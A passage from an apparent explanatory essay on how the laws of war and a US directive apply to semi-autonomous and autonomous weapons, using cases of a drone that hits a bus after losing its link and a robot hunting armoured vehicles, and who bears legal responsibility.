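Armies may use weapons that they can't call back, such as artillery shells, and the directive treats many fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. If the drone had hit the truck a few seconds after losing contact, the attack would have been lawful, provided that the operator had good grounds for targeting the truck. The duty to call off an attack doesn't help much here, because the operator could see the bus but had no way to stop the attack.

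Under the directive, the switch to the bus was an unintended engagement. An American drone should have been designed and tested to keep that risk low, but as a semi-autonomous weapon it would not have needed the senior reviews. The Geneva drafts might not cover the drone, since they deal with systems that can select targets and this one was only supposed to follow the operator's choice. The rules that governments are writing for autonomous weapons might therefore not protect the bus passengers, although the ordinary laws of war still would.

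The operator answers for choosing the truck. If the operator knew that the software often confused vehicles on busy roads, the decision to use it there is also in question. More of the responsibility may lie with the commander who let the drone continue without a link and the officials who fielded it without testing it near civilian traffic. A criminal case would still be difficult, because prosecutors generally have to prove that someone intended to attack civilians or, in some courts, knowingly risked hitting them. Here everyone meant to hit the truck.

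It is also unclear how long an operator's choice of target remains valid after the link fails. A targeted truck is probably still in the same place three seconds later, but after ten minutes it could be parked outside a school. If a commander can set the drone to break off its attack near civilians, doing so looks like a feasible precaution, but no rule states when the commander must use that setting.

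### A robot sent to attack whatever it finds

An order to attack anything in an area, taken literally, is unlawful because it does not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A more realistic order would send an armed robot to attack armoured vehicles within a marked area for an hour.

No current treaty specifically bans this. The robot would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, so an American version would need both senior reviews or a waiver. It would also have to stay within the area, time and other limits that its commander intended. Its use could be lawful in a desert where reconnaissance had found only tanks, but unlawful in a village where it couldn't tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor.

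The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car can cross a ten-kilometre area in ten minutes. If the commander checks the area just before launch and the robot searches for targets there for an hour, it spends most of that time among vehicles that may have arrived after the check. A shorter mission or a smaller area would reduce the problem. So would a drone overhead and a link that lets someone stop the robot.

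Infantry would be harder to attack lawfully. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but may have the same shape and heat signature as before. The Red Cross's proposal would forbid the robot to target people. Existing law might allow it to target soldiers if it could reliably recognise surrender and injury, but no army has publicly shown that its robots can.

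If the robot destroys a school bus, the commander who chose the weapon, the area and the time limit is the first to answer for it. The order might be a crime if the commander knew the robot could not recognise a bus, but without that knowledge it is much harder to hold the commander criminally responsible. Courts can punish commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a robot can't commit a crime, so that rule doesn't easily apply. This is a weakness in the case for control through command, which treats the machine somewhat like a subordinate.

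The dispute about verification matters most here. If a class of targets is specific enough, the commander may have completed most of the legal assessment before launch. If Sari is right, a person or machine must still verify each vehicle when the robot finds it. His paper leaves room for the machine to do part of this verification, whereas the December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations. Neither the directive nor the laws of war specifies how large the area may be or how many hours the robot may hunt there alone.
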